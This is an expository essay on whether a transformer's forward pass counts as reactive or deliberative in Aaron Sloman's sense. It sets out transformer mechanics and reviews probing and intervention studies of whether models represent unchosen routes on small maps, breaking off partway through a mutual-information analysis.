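# Telling reactive from deliberative mechanisms, with a transformer's forward pass as the test case

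## Reactive and deliberative mechanisms, and what one forward pass does

Researchers who study animals, people and machines as information processors often sort the mechanisms inside them into two kinds. A reactive mechanism responds directly to what it detects, while a deliberative mechanism represents several options, compares them and selects one before acting. A reactive mechanism is enough to explain why a moth drops out of the air when it hears a bat. It is much harder to explain a traveller's ticket purchase that way if she [weighed] the train against the plane first. Psychologists, philosophers and AI engineers all use the distinction, and engineers have built machines of both kinds and many that combine them.

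Transformers are harder to classify as reactive or deliberative. A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It produces text in small pieces, running once through its layers for each piece, and each run is called a forward pass. Nobody writes a planning procedure into the network. Training adjusts its numerical weights until it predicts text well, and whatever procedures it ends up with are by-products of that. Whether any of these procedures counts as deliberation within a single pass depends on what deliberation requires and what a pass consists of.

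### Sloman's definitions

The version of the distinction that is easiest to turn into tests comes from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, argued that words such as "fear" stay vague until one says what sort of architecture the frightened creature has. An architecture, in this sense, is the set of parts in a mind or machine, together with what each part does and how information flows between them. Sloman proposed a general scheme for describing architectures, called CogAff, with three layers that can run at the same time. (They have nothing to do with the layers of a neural network.)

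In the reactive layer, a sensor detects a state, which immediately triggers a response. In the deliberative layer, the system can consider alternative actions, categorise and evaluate them, and select or reject them. Sloman calls this "what if" reasoning, and it may also include working out what could have happened in the past or how the present might have been different. The third layer, meta-management, monitors and partly controls the rest of the system. Sloman allowed for animals that have reactive and deliberative layers but no meta-management. On this scheme, a creature can deliberate without being able to observe itself doing so, and a language model that gives a poor account of its own planning might still plan.

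Sloman's example is an animal that runs from a threat. One animal may run because its genes have fixed an automatic reaction, while another understands what the threat implies and decides to run. The two may look identical from outside. Sloman held that watching an animal could never settle which architecture it has, because infinitely many architectures could produce any given lifetime of behaviour.

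Sloman argued that deliberation could evolve even though a purely reactive system could in principle produce the same behaviour, because the reactive system would need a stored reaction for every kind of circumstance and a history long and varied enough to supply them all. He guessed that, for a human-like creature, the time and brain size required would probably not fit into the physical universe, but he gave no calculation. His guess applies only partly to language models. They train on far more text than any person reads, so stored reactions are a more serious rival explanation for their behaviour than for an animal's. But there are far too many possible sentences for any network to store a reply to each, so something in the network must generalise, though generalising is much less than comparing options.

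In the same paper, Sloman suggested that the deliberative layer may have begun as a copy of an associative memory, a store of learned links between situations and responses, inside a purely reactive animal. The original continued to select reactions to the current situation, while the copy gradually came to predict the results of possible actions. Sloman called this highly speculative. Even if the history is wrong, the idea shows that the same machinery can serve either role, depending on whether its output drives the response directly or is a prediction about an option the system may still reject.

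### Reactive does not mean stateless

Sloman's definition allows a reactive mechanism to have memory and to go through internal steps between input and output. Its sensors may detect internal states, and its responses may be internal changes. One reaction can alter a stored value, which can then trigger another reaction or change its strength, so long chains of reactions can build up inside the system before anything happens outside it. A thermostat that waits ten minutes after switching the boiler off before it will switch it on again uses a timer as memory, and it is still reactive. Reactive systems can also learn, and they can do impressive things. Sloman's example is termites, which apparently use only reactive mechanisms to build mounds with air conditioning and nursery chambers.

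So a purely reactive mechanism can have memory, learn and go through many internal steps. But it can't represent something it might do, assess it and then decline to do it. Transformers can have dozens of layers and keep intermediate results from earlier text, but neither fact is evidence of deliberation.

### Proto-deliberative mechanisms

People have often talked at cross-purposes about a case between simple reaction and full deliberation, in which a component can evaluate two possible actions and then select one. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) recalled meeting people who would call any such component "deliberative". He had used the word more narrowly, for a mechanism that can consider, evaluate and select between alternative multi-step actions, and that describes them in a formalism with compositional semantics. In such a formalism, the meaning of a whole description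 depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, as in a sentence or a line of algebra.

The example that prompted the remark was a neural network with a winner-takes-all rule. Each unit in such a network is tied to one reaction, such as "approach" or "flee". The input excites several units at once, and each inhibits the others until the most strongly excited unit suppresses the rest and its reaction goes ahead. The network never represents where approaching or fleeing would lead, even though selecting one of several active options resembles making a choice. Sloman called such a mechanism proto-deliberative and counted it as a variety of reactive system. He claimed only that people who want to understand each other have to agree on where to draw the line, not that this was the one correct place.

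The two papers support two working definitions. A reactive mechanism produces internal or external responses without constructing and comparing possible multi-step futures. A deliberative mechanism represents alternative possibilities, compares them and selects one based on that comparison. For a language model, the closest equivalent to a single action is producing one token, and a multi-step future is a longer stretch of text, such as the rest of a sentence or the next line of a poem.

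### Four marks of deliberation

Sloman's descriptions imply four more specific properties. Each can serve as a mark of deliberation, meaning a property we can test a mechanism for.

The most basic feature of a deliberative mechanism is that it can construct hypothetical alternatives, representing a situation that isn't real without treating it as real. If an animal jumped whenever its brain represented jumping over a stream, that representation would be a motor command. To count as an option, it has to be able to occur without the jump. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, described one way to build in this ability, which is to hold some information in "encapsulated" modes that block its normal uses. Planning and counterfactual reasoning both need the ability, and so does representing another person's mistaken belief, such as that there are fairies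 in the garden, without coming to share it. In a language model, one would look for a continuation that was open to the model but that it did not produce.

Deliberation also requires comparing the options and selecting one. Some assessment of the options, such as where each would lead, has to affect which one the mechanism selects. The winner-takes-all network can have several options active without comparing them in this way, because each unit's strength comes from whatever triggered it. A mechanism that compares its options badly still deliberates, since Sloman set no standard for how good the assessment must be. He noted that the depth, precision and validity of "what if" reasoning can vary.

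Sloman's requirement of compositional semantics gives one way to tell deliberative mechanisms from reactive ones, by the form of their descriptions. He wrote in 2004 that all organisms use some information in the form of single quantities or lists of quantities, but only some can also handle rich structures that vary in depth and complexity, such as plans or the parse tree of a sentence. The plan "fetch the stick, then use it to reach the fruit" has a role for a tool, a role for a target, and an order. If a rake replaces the stick, the rest of the plan can stay the same. A mechanism with one fixed slot for each familiar plan could not represent the version with the rake until someone added a slot for it. Linking a role to a value so that either can change independently is called variable binding. It is a modest part of what Sloman required, since a system might bind values to roles and still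 fail on deeply nested structures, but experimenters can look for it.

Everything inside a transformer is a list of quantities, but that alone doesn't settle which side of Sloman's contrast it falls on. A computer stores a parse tree as a string of ones and zeros, and the string counts as a tree because the program's operations treat it as having a tree's parts. For a transformer, the answer likewise depends on whether its operations treat a vector as having separable parts or as an undivided pattern.

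The last mark of a deliberative mechanism is a reusable workspace. In the 2001 paper, Sloman wrote that the deliberative layer needs symbolic reasoning capabilities that use a short-term re-usable memory, and he listed the type and size of that memory among the things that determine how effective deliberation is. The memory must be reusable because options are temporary and their number isn't known in advance. After working out where one option leads, the mechanism must keep its assessment, clear away the working, and use the same space for another option. A separate permanent store for each possible option would use up the resources that deliberation was meant to save.

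Sloman also required a sophisticated long-term memory, with generalisations abstract enough to support predictions about cases the system has never met. A system needs such generalisations to answer "what if" questions. But reactive systems can also have trainable long-term memories, and any large language model has a great deal of learned knowledge in its weights. Finding such a memory therefore does little to distinguish deliberative mechanisms from reactive ones, so it is better treated as a precondition for deliberation than as a sign of it.

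Two of the four marks, hypothetical alternatives and their comparison, make a process deliberation, and comparison requires alternatives to compare. The other two, binding and a workspace, could help a mechanism deliberate well about new situations, but they don't make it deliberative. A pocket calculator evaluating a long expression puts values into roles and keeps intermediate results in a temporary store, yet it doesn't deliberate about anything.

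### A definition that requires symbols

A different definition was influential in AI in the 1990s. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) surveyed the theory and design of agents, which are systems that act on their own in some environment. It defined a deliberative agent as one that contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and makes decisions by logical, or at least pseudo-logical, reasoning, through pattern matching and the manipulation of symbols. This definition was based on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that a physical system which combines symbols into structures and operates on them by coded instructions is capable of general intelligent action. *Alternative Approaches* (1994), the part of the survey on reactive systems, defined a reactive architecture as one that has no central symbolic world model and does not use complex symbolic reasoning.

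On a plain reading of this definition, a transformer's forward pass is not deliberative, because no engineer gives the transformer a symbolic model of the world or rules of inference. That leaves little to investigate. One could reply that training might have produced something that works like a set of symbols. The dispute would then be about what "explicit" means, and how readable an internal code must be before it counts as a symbolic model.

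Sloman's definition of deliberation and Wooldridge and Jennings's also disagree about systems other than neural networks. A program that derives a single action from a set of axioms satisfies Wooldridge and Jennings's definition but fails Sloman's, because it never compares that action with another. An animal that imagines two routes as pictures and takes the shorter one would satisfy much of Sloman's description but fail Wooldridge and Jennings's. Under Wooldridge and Jennings's definitions, a system with a symbolic world model but no complex reasoning over it is neither deliberative nor reactive.

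The two approaches are closer than these cases suggest, since Sloman also wrote about symbolic reasoning. But the forms of representation listed in Sloman's 2008 paper include maps, pictures and differential equations as well as logic and sentences, and the definition depends mainly on what a mechanism does with its representations. The definition therefore suits a trained network, whose internal code nobody chose, and it allows the question to be tested experimentally.

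### One forward pass, step by step

A forward pass turns text into a probability for every possible next piece of text. Before the network runs, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token the network looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. In the smallest version of GPT-2 the list has 768 numbers. The network also needs information about the order of the tokens, which some designs add to these vectors and others build into the attention step.

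From here on, every position in the text has its own vector, and the layers modify it one after another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the standard equations. If h stands for the vectors at all positions as they enter a layer, the layer does two things:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

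The plus signs mean that each step computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of replacing the vector. The vectors that leave the last layer are therefore the original token vectors plus the updates from every attention step and feed-forward block. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and describe the components as reading from it and writing to it. Real models also rescale the vectors at each step, an operation called layer normalisation. Barez and colleagues leave it out of the equations because, for a fixed input, it mostly reweights the contributions.

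Attention moves information between positions. An attention step has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by these matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update position t, the head computes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position it can draw on, which gives a high score where the two vectors align. It divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, to keep the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses these weights to average the values at those positions, multiplies the average by one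 more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at t.

In the text "The key is in the drawer, so open the", some head may have a query at the final "the" that aligns well with the key vector at "drawer". The head then puts most of its attention weight on "drawer" and moves information about the drawer to the final "the", where the model has to predict the next word. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

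The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, usually to several times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero and left the rest alone), and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of the evidence, attention broadly routes and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward blocks transform it within each position and often supply stored facts. Newer models keep this outline but use variants of both parts. Llama 3's attention heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 divides its feed-forward blocks among many "experts", only a few of which run for any one token.

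After the last layer, the network takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, z. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The forward pass ends there. A separate, simple rule then picks the next token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities.

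This list of probabilities has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, sensible or not, and a crude program that only counts how often one word follows another can produce a list of the same form, so it should not be read as a list of considered options. Each entry also concerns a single step. The probabilities must sum to one, so when one token's probability rises, the probability of others must fall, much as in Sloman's winner-takes-all network. Taken alone, the output stage is proto-deliberative at most. Any fuller deliberation in a forward pass would have to happen in the layers before the softmax.

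To continue the text, the system appends the new token and runs another pass. Because no position draws on later ones, the keys and values at earlier positions do not change when new text arrives, and the system keeps them in memory as cached states. The new pass computes vectors only for the new token, and its attention heads use the cached keys and values at every layer. A result computed at one position can therefore influence later passes even if it never appeared in the text. Each pass adds entries to the cache but does not change the old ones, which limits the cache's use as a workspace.

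The equations of a forward pass don't settle whether it is reactive or deliberative. The pass looks reactive, because information goes through a fixed number of layers, each of which runs once, and comes out as a response. But the components of any computer are reactive in the same way when examined closely enough, even when the computer is running a chess program that compares lines of play. Sloman placed the mechanisms of mind at the level of virtual machines, meaning the information a system represents and what it does with that information, rather than at the level of the parts that carry it out. The equations fix how many steps a pass has and where information can flow, but what the vectors come to represent depends on the weights, and researchers have to find that out by experiment.

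## Setting up the test: which computation is judged and what counts as evidence

Before looking for any of the four marks in a transformer, we have to decide how much of its computation to judge. We could judge the work at a single text position, everything between the prompt and the next token, or a long run of passes in which the model writes text and reads it back. We also have to decide what counts as evidence, because very different mechanisms can give the same answer. A small route problem shows why both decisions matter.

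### A route problem with two possible first steps

Roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. The model's prompt lists these four roads, the start (A) and the goal (D), and the model must name the first step. The right answer is B, and the model could produce it in several ways.

If the same map came up often in training, the model needs only a stored entry along the lines of "at A, heading for D, go to B". *ALPINE* (2024), a study of path-finding in language models, derived the entries that training on next-token prediction favours:

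P(next = k | current = i, goal = j) = N(i, j, k) / N(i, j)

N(i, j) is the number of times the training routes passed through i on the way to j, and N(i, j, k) is the number of those times that the next step was k. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes a version with two tables, one showing which places are neighbours and the other showing which places eventually lead to which. At A, the procedure picks at random from the neighbours that lead to D, and here B is the only one. The second table summarises journeys of many steps, but the model doesn't work out any journey while answering, so this version is reactive, like the first.

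On a new map with invented names, the model can't answer from memory, but it can copy. This needs only an attention head that finds the earlier mention of D in the list of roads and copies the place next to it, which is B. This mechanism is also reactive, and it doesn't use C or E. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) left two-step maps out of their experiments in *The Depth Ceiling* because this shortcut solves them.

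When the branches are longer, copying the place next to the goal no longer works, because that place is not the first step. The model can still work backwards from the goal, one road at a time, until it reaches the start. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which used maps with several branches running out from a centre, called this a straightforward solution, because only one path leads back from the goal. Working backwards takes several steps and produces a route that the model has not yet taken. But it falls short of deliberation on the definition drawn from Sloman, because it produces only one route and so leaves the model no alternatives to compare.

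A deliberative solution would represent both A–B–D and A–C–E, register that only the first reaches the goal, and choose B for that reason. The model should therefore contain a record that going to C leads to E, even though neither place appears in the answer. The answer should also depend on this record. If an experimenter altered the model's internal state so that C seemed to lead to D and B to E, the answer should change to C. A model that works backwards from D doesn't use the C branch, so an experimenter could erase everything it holds about C and E without changing its answer.

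The four-road map illustrates these mechanisms but is too easy for an experiment, which needs new names, roads in shuffled order and branches at least three roads long.

### How much of the computation to judge

The smallest unit is one text position, meaning the stack of layers above a single token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) used this unit in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* and called the computation at each position a separate forward pass. They tested whether a model does work at one position solely to help at later ones, which they called pre-caching. In one test, a two-layer transformer received a stream of random numbers, and some of its answers required a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers. The model learned to compute each sine as soon as the number arrived, even when only one answer in a hundred required the sum. When the researchers prevented errors at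 later positions from adjusting the computation at earlier ones during training, the model's error rose from below 0.1 to about 1. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

In their terms, one forward pass had prepared something for another. But a transformer can process all the positions of a prompt together, and most researchers call that a single pass. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on storing long texts compactly, gives the usual names for the two phases. Prefill is the single pass over the prompt, and decode is the series of passes, linked by cached states, that produces the reply.

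The verdict on a network can depend on how much of its computation we judge. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find routes through branching maps of 16 places and studied how it did so. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new maps. At the last text position, the model copies in the goal and then traces the route back one road per layer, for up to five roads. If we judge only this chain, the model follows a single trail and considers no alternatives. But at other positions, whose own tokens are no longer needed for the task, it builds more trails backwards from other places on the map. The late layers then join any that overlap with the main trail. If we judge the whole pass, the model holds several partial routes at once. It doesn't compare them, since it joins trails that share a place without assessing where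 they lead, but this is still much closer to having alternatives than following a single trail is.

A model can do far more over a series of passes if it is allowed to write things down. Xu and colleagues tested models on maps with several branches of equal length. When the models had to answer immediately, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve problems up to five steps deep. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that the researchers could only prompt with examples, managed seven. Models trained to write out the route backwards before answering learned twenty-step problems, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

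Writing helps because it lets a model's shallow layers use results from its deep ones. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that a result from a deep layer at one position can't otherwise reach the shallow layers at any later position. In their example, a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". A model may settle on "river bank" only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers at the following words can't use that result, so the model may answer a question about cash machines as if the man were at a financial institution. If the model writes "river bank" as output, the words become input that every layer can use. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, treats this loop through the output as the only recurrence a transformer has, and a very shallow one.

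The cached states don't provide another such loop. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, proved that cached keys and values contain nothing beyond what the residual stream holds at the same positions. They then had six models generate 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, recomputing everything, and each model produced the same tokens both times. A series of cached passes is therefore equivalent to one pass over all the text so far, and generating adds only the tokens the model picks along the way.

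Those tokens usually carry the reasoning, but they don't have to. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations to solve without written working. It got 31% right when it had to answer immediately and 61% when a row of meaningless dots came between the question and the answer. Without the dots, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With the dots, they appeared in the same order but spread across the dots' positions. Replacing the cached states at the dots with those from a different problem moved that problem's answer from around 236th to around 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the model was using those states. If the experimenter supplies the dots, all of this happens in one pass. Kimi K2.5 also did better when it produced the dots itself, which takes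 a series of passes even though the dots have no content.

The best unit for judging whether a model deliberates before committing to a word is the single pass, meaning every layer at every position that contributes to one next-token prediction. The text so far counts as given, including any part the model wrote. One position is too small a unit because attention brings in work from other positions. A series of passes is too large because a model that writes out two plans and then picks one has represented both on the page, whatever happened inside it. Computation at the filler dots therefore counts as part of the pass, while written reasoning is part of its input. A rhyme that a model represents throughout a line of verse spans many passes, so we have to examine what each one did.

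The disadvantage of this unit is its size. A long prompt has thousands of positions, each with dozens of layers, and a search through all of them may well find something that resembles an unchosen option. So the evidence has to show that the option affected the prediction.

### Three claims about an unchosen option

Sloman's argument that behaviour can't reveal architecture applies to the route problem, where memory, copying, working backwards and deliberation all give the answer B. Sloman thought looking inside an animal would be no easier. He compared it to recovering the design of a large old program without its specifications, with the added difficulty that we don't know whether neurons or molecules do most of an animal's information processing. Transformers are easier to examine because researchers know every part and connection, can record any activation, and can rerun the same input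 with one number changed to see what happens. Researchers still have to work out what the activations represent.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, a preprint from November, sets out what they would have to show. Sion's starting point was a 2007 experiment by Adam Johnson and David Redish, who recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze. The places that they decoded from the activity ran ahead of the rat, sometimes along one path and then along the other. To show something similar in a language model, Sion argues, one has to keep three claims apart. The model may hold information about a possible future, it may be constructing or working on that information, and the information may help to cause its choice. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. For the unchosen route in the example, they come to this:

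| Claim about the route A–C–E | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Content: the model holds information about where C leads | A probe, with controls | The probe names E, and its answer changes when only the end of the C road changes |
| Computation: the model puts the route together while answering | A controlled contrast between problems that need more or less search | Signs of the route take more layers to appear as the C branch gets longer |
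| Guidance: the route affects the choice | An intervention | Altering the record of where C leads changes the answer from B to C |

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. They run the network on thousands of inputs, save the activations at a chosen layer and position, and label each set with the fact they are looking for. They train the probe to predict the label, usually with a simple linear formula, and test it on inputs it hasn't seen. High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but Barez and colleagues list several reasons why it may not show more than that. The probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the target, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. A powerful enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. And even if the information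 is there, later layers may never use it.

A further problem with probing for future words is that the same features can help predict both the next word and later ones. Wu and his colleagues called these features "breadcrumbs" when the model computes them for the next word and they happen to help with later words too. They found that breadcrumbs explained most of what they saw in small language models such as GPT-2, and that pre-caching became noticeable in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the idea on Google's Gemma 2 by training a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The map relied more on features that served the next token than on features the model had learned for the sake of later ones. A probe can therefore read a future word from a model that isn't planning it, so the claim about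 computation needs a contrast in which the amount of search changes and everything else stays as similar as possible.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation during a run and measure the effect on the output. The most common kind is activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how far the prediction moves. Brinkmann and colleagues used both probing and intervention on the extra trails that their model builds away from the last position. A probe recovered these trails with a score of about 93 out of 100. The researchers then replaced them with trails from a different map. The predictions didn't change on routes of up to four roads, barely changed on routes of five, and changed a great deal on longer ones. The model therefore depends on the extra trails only when the main one is too short, which the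 probe's score could not have shown.

They also used a stricter method called causal scrubbing, which tests a claim about what an activation stands for. They claimed that each layer's attention head adds the place one road further back from the goal. If so, swapping a head's output between two maps that have the same place at that distance from the goal should not hurt performance. When they made these swaps, the model kept nearly all of its performance on routes of up to five roads.

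Interventions have their own weaknesses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has found and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Its inventors found that a probe's accuracy need not correspond to how much the information mattered for the task. But the removal has to be complete and must leave unrelated information alone. If it damages something else, the output may change because of that damage. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that a successful intervention shows only that changing an activation changes the output under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the activation is the whole mechanism, or that the effect would occur with other prompts.

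### A search for the road not taken

Other researchers had already decoded unused paths from language models, for example in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025). Sion wanted to know what such results can prove, and tested only the claim about content. The errors found along the way are as useful as the final result.

Each problem was a small map with two possible first moves, each leading to a separate branch with rewards at the ends. The model had to name the better first move with a single letter. Three models did too badly on the easiest maps to be worth studying, so Sion settled on Google's Gemma-4-31B, which got 60 out of 60 right on maps two steps deep and 48 out of 60 at four steps. Sion then tested whether a probe could use the activations at the last position before the answer to identify a place on the branch the model had not chosen.

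The original target was the place at the end of that branch. In all 300 pilot maps checked, it had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it by looking for the smallest number. Sion changed the target to the second place along the branch, which the probe had to pick out of six candidates. The probe succeeded only if it picked the right place in both of two related versions of a map. Independent guesses would both be right about 1 time in 36, or 0.028.

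Sion preregistered the test, fixing the probe and the pass mark before opening the test data. On 293 pairs of maps, the probe scored 0.020, slightly below guessing. A baseline that used only seven features of the prompt's text and the model's choice, and none of the model's activations, scored 0.195. The probe failed, and comparing it only with guessing would not have shown that the prompt's text and the model's choice together revealed part of the answer.

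Sion then looked for the cause and found a fault in the probe. It compared the model's activations with a fixed vector for each place name, taken out of context. With these vectors, the probe could not reliably identify even places on the chosen branch that the prompt named explicitly. Simpler probes easily decoded other facts from the same model, such as which move it was about to choose. When Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the model's activations at the point where it processed each name, the score on pairs rose to about 0.69.

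The probe's apparent success didn't require any information about the unchosen route. Each map had only two places at the second step, one on each branch, so a probe could identify the place on the chosen branch and get the other by elimination. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it scored 0.818, higher than the 0.688 of the probe that decoded the unchosen place directly. The four-road map has the same flaw, because a probe that identifies D as the end of the chosen route can get E by elimination.

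The repaired test removed this shortcut. The unchosen branch now split into two forks, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In a matching map, the forks swapped roles, while the model's choice, the chosen branch and the list of places stayed the same. The lines that differed between the maps came after the names of both forks. Because no position in a transformer draws on later ones, the activations at those names were bit-for-bit identical in the two maps. A decoder that used only the names and the choice had to give the same answer for both maps, so it could be right at most half the time.

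The scoring rule was also flawed. Sion had planned to count a pair as correct only if the probe was right on both maps, and to treat 0.25 as chance. In a simulation, a decoder that had no information about the correct answers but gave opposite answers for the two maps scored 0.50 and passed every time. The new rule scored each map separately against a chance level of 0.50.

Sion also required the probe to detect information known to be present. At first, it identified a place on the chosen branch with an accuracy of only 0.399, below the pass mark of 0.80, and Sion set aside that round's result as uninformative. With more training data and a different layer, this accuracy rose to 0.886, and the probe identified how the chosen branch continued with an accuracy of 0.756. For the unchosen branch, its accuracy was 0.521 (p = 0.18), which means a probe with no information would do at least this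 well about 18% of the time.

Despite this null result, the model may have held information about the unchosen route. The 95% interval ran from 0.480 to 0.557, so the data are compatible with a small real effect. Sion estimated that if the true advantage were about 0.02, even a new test with 600 groups of maps would have only about a 35% chance of detecting it. The controls showed that the probe could read the chosen branch, but the model might encode an unchosen branch in a form that this type of probe can't read. The result counts against the idea that the state just before the answer represents both branches equally plainly, although the chosen and unchosen tests were not closely matched.

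The choice of unit matters here too, because the probe read only one layer at the last position, a small part of a pass. Information about the forks could have been at any earlier position after the lines that differed, and the probe would have missed it. When Sion moved those lines ahead of the names, so that the activations at the names could reflect them, accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 0.703. That comparison was exploratory, and the probe may have been picking up facts about the map rather than a route the model had worked out. But it shows that a probe's success on the same question can depend on which positions carry the information.

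## Testing whether the pass represents alternatives it does not choose

A mechanism has the first mark of deliberation if it represents a possibility that is neither present nor chosen, and represents what that possibility would lead to. The prompt for the four-road map lists a road from C to E. A model that only stores this road has a fact about the map. To have the first mark, it must represent something closer to "going to C would end at E" while answering B.

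Sion defines an unchosen alternative in much the same way, as a continuation of an available action that the model does not take. Researchers can use this definition to decide what to look for without assuming that the model represents alternatives. An experimenter who changes where C leads and compares the two runs has considered an alternative, but the model may not have.

A mechanism can have this mark without working out consequences on the spot. Some learning systems store predictions of which states usually follow which, known as successor representations, and Sion notes that these can support flexible choices without simulating every route. The pass has no stored predictions for a new map with invented names, so it must have assembled any information it holds about C's destination from the prompt.

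### Whether a spread of probabilities is enough

Every forward pass ends with probabilities for tokens that the model won't produce. If a pass gives B a probability of 0.8 and C 0.15, one could take the 0.15 as evidence that the pass represented C as an alternative.

There is a respectable argument for this. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) takes the basic object of prediction to be a probability distribution over whole futures, and derives the next-token probabilities from it:

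P(next = k) = Σ P(future), summed over all futures that begin with k

Suppose a model predicts that 50% of travellers leaving A will take A–B–D, 30% A–C–E and 20% A–C–F. It then gives C a probability of 0.5, the sum for the two journeys through C. Sion also accepts that a probability distribution can represent several possible futures.

But the sum discards where C leads, which is what matters for deliberation. C would get the same 0.5 whether everyone who went there continued to E or nobody did. A network can also produce a sensible spread without representing where any of its options lead. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) discusses an earlier experiment on maps with D branches running out from a centre. Three language models, including a fine-tuned GPT-2, picked the right first step no more than one time in D, even when D was 2. Training pushes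 a model in that position to give each first step a probability of about 1/D. When D is 2, its output then looks like an open choice between two roads, although the model can't identify which one reaches the goal.

The network can also register alternatives that do not appear in its output. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) studied sentences that are easy to misread at first. In "The dog walked round the park barked", "walked" looks like the main verb until "barked" arrives, whereas "taken" in the same place would cause no confusion. Distances between GPT-2's hidden states showed traces of such misreadings even in sentences where the confusion could have arisen but never did. The usual measure, based on how improbable each next word was, did not detect them. A second reading of earlier words is not an option with consequences, but the result is a reason to look for alternatives in the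 layers as well as in the output.

A spread of probabilities therefore doesn't meet the criterion by itself. It is still useful for measurement, because if the network represents where C leads, changing that representation should change C's probability.

### Comparing unused paths with decoys

*Internal Planning in Language Models* looked for representations of unused paths in a network's layers. The researchers trained networks with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-3 Small on maps with 28 place names. The prompt listed the roads in random order, and the model wrote a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each map had two correct paths and one incorrect path, the decoy, and the three shared no intermediate places. Short paths had two places between start and goal, and long ones had four. The researchers analysed only the maps for which the model wrote one of the correct paths, leaving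 the other unused.

The activations from a whole prompt contain too many numbers to compare with paths directly, so the researchers trained a second network, a vector-quantised autoencoder, to compress them. Its encoder turns the activations at every prompt position, in every layer but the last, into a single vector. The network then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a numbered codebook. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from that entry alone, which forces the codes to keep the main differences between passes. The entry's number, such as 17, serves as a code for the model's entire computation on the prompt. Another autoencoder assigns a code to each path.

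The researchers then measured the mutual information between the two codes, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. As an example, take 100 maps, two possible codes for the pass and two for the unused correct path:

| | Path code X | Path code Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pass code 1 | 40 maps | 10 maps |
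| Pass code 2 | 10 maps | 40 maps |

Each code occurs on half the maps. If the codes were unrelated, every cell would hold about 25 maps and the mutual information would be zero. With these counts, it is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. A perfect match would give 1 bit. If the decoy's table had 30s and 20s instead of 40s and 10s, its mutual information would be about 0.03 bits, and the ratio of the two figures would be about 9.6.

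The researchers divided the information shared with the unused correct path by the information shared with the decoy. They reported this ratio for models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, and for models trained to predict several future tokens at once.

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
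| Several tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above one, so the pass over the prompt shares more information with the unused correct path than with the decoy. Recovery by elimination is unlikely to explain this, because ruling out the places on the chosen path narrows down the decoy and the unused correct path equally. On both tasks the more accurate model also had the higher ratio, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a link.

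A ratio doesn't show the amount of information. In the invented example, a ratio of 9.6 came from only 0.28 bits and 0.03 bits. The researchers warn that the size of their measure depends on the number of codes and on what the compression discards, and they compare values only within one setting. The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 therefore doesn't mean that the model holds a fifth as much information about alternatives on long paths. The method also averages over many maps, so it can't identify what the model represented on any single map.

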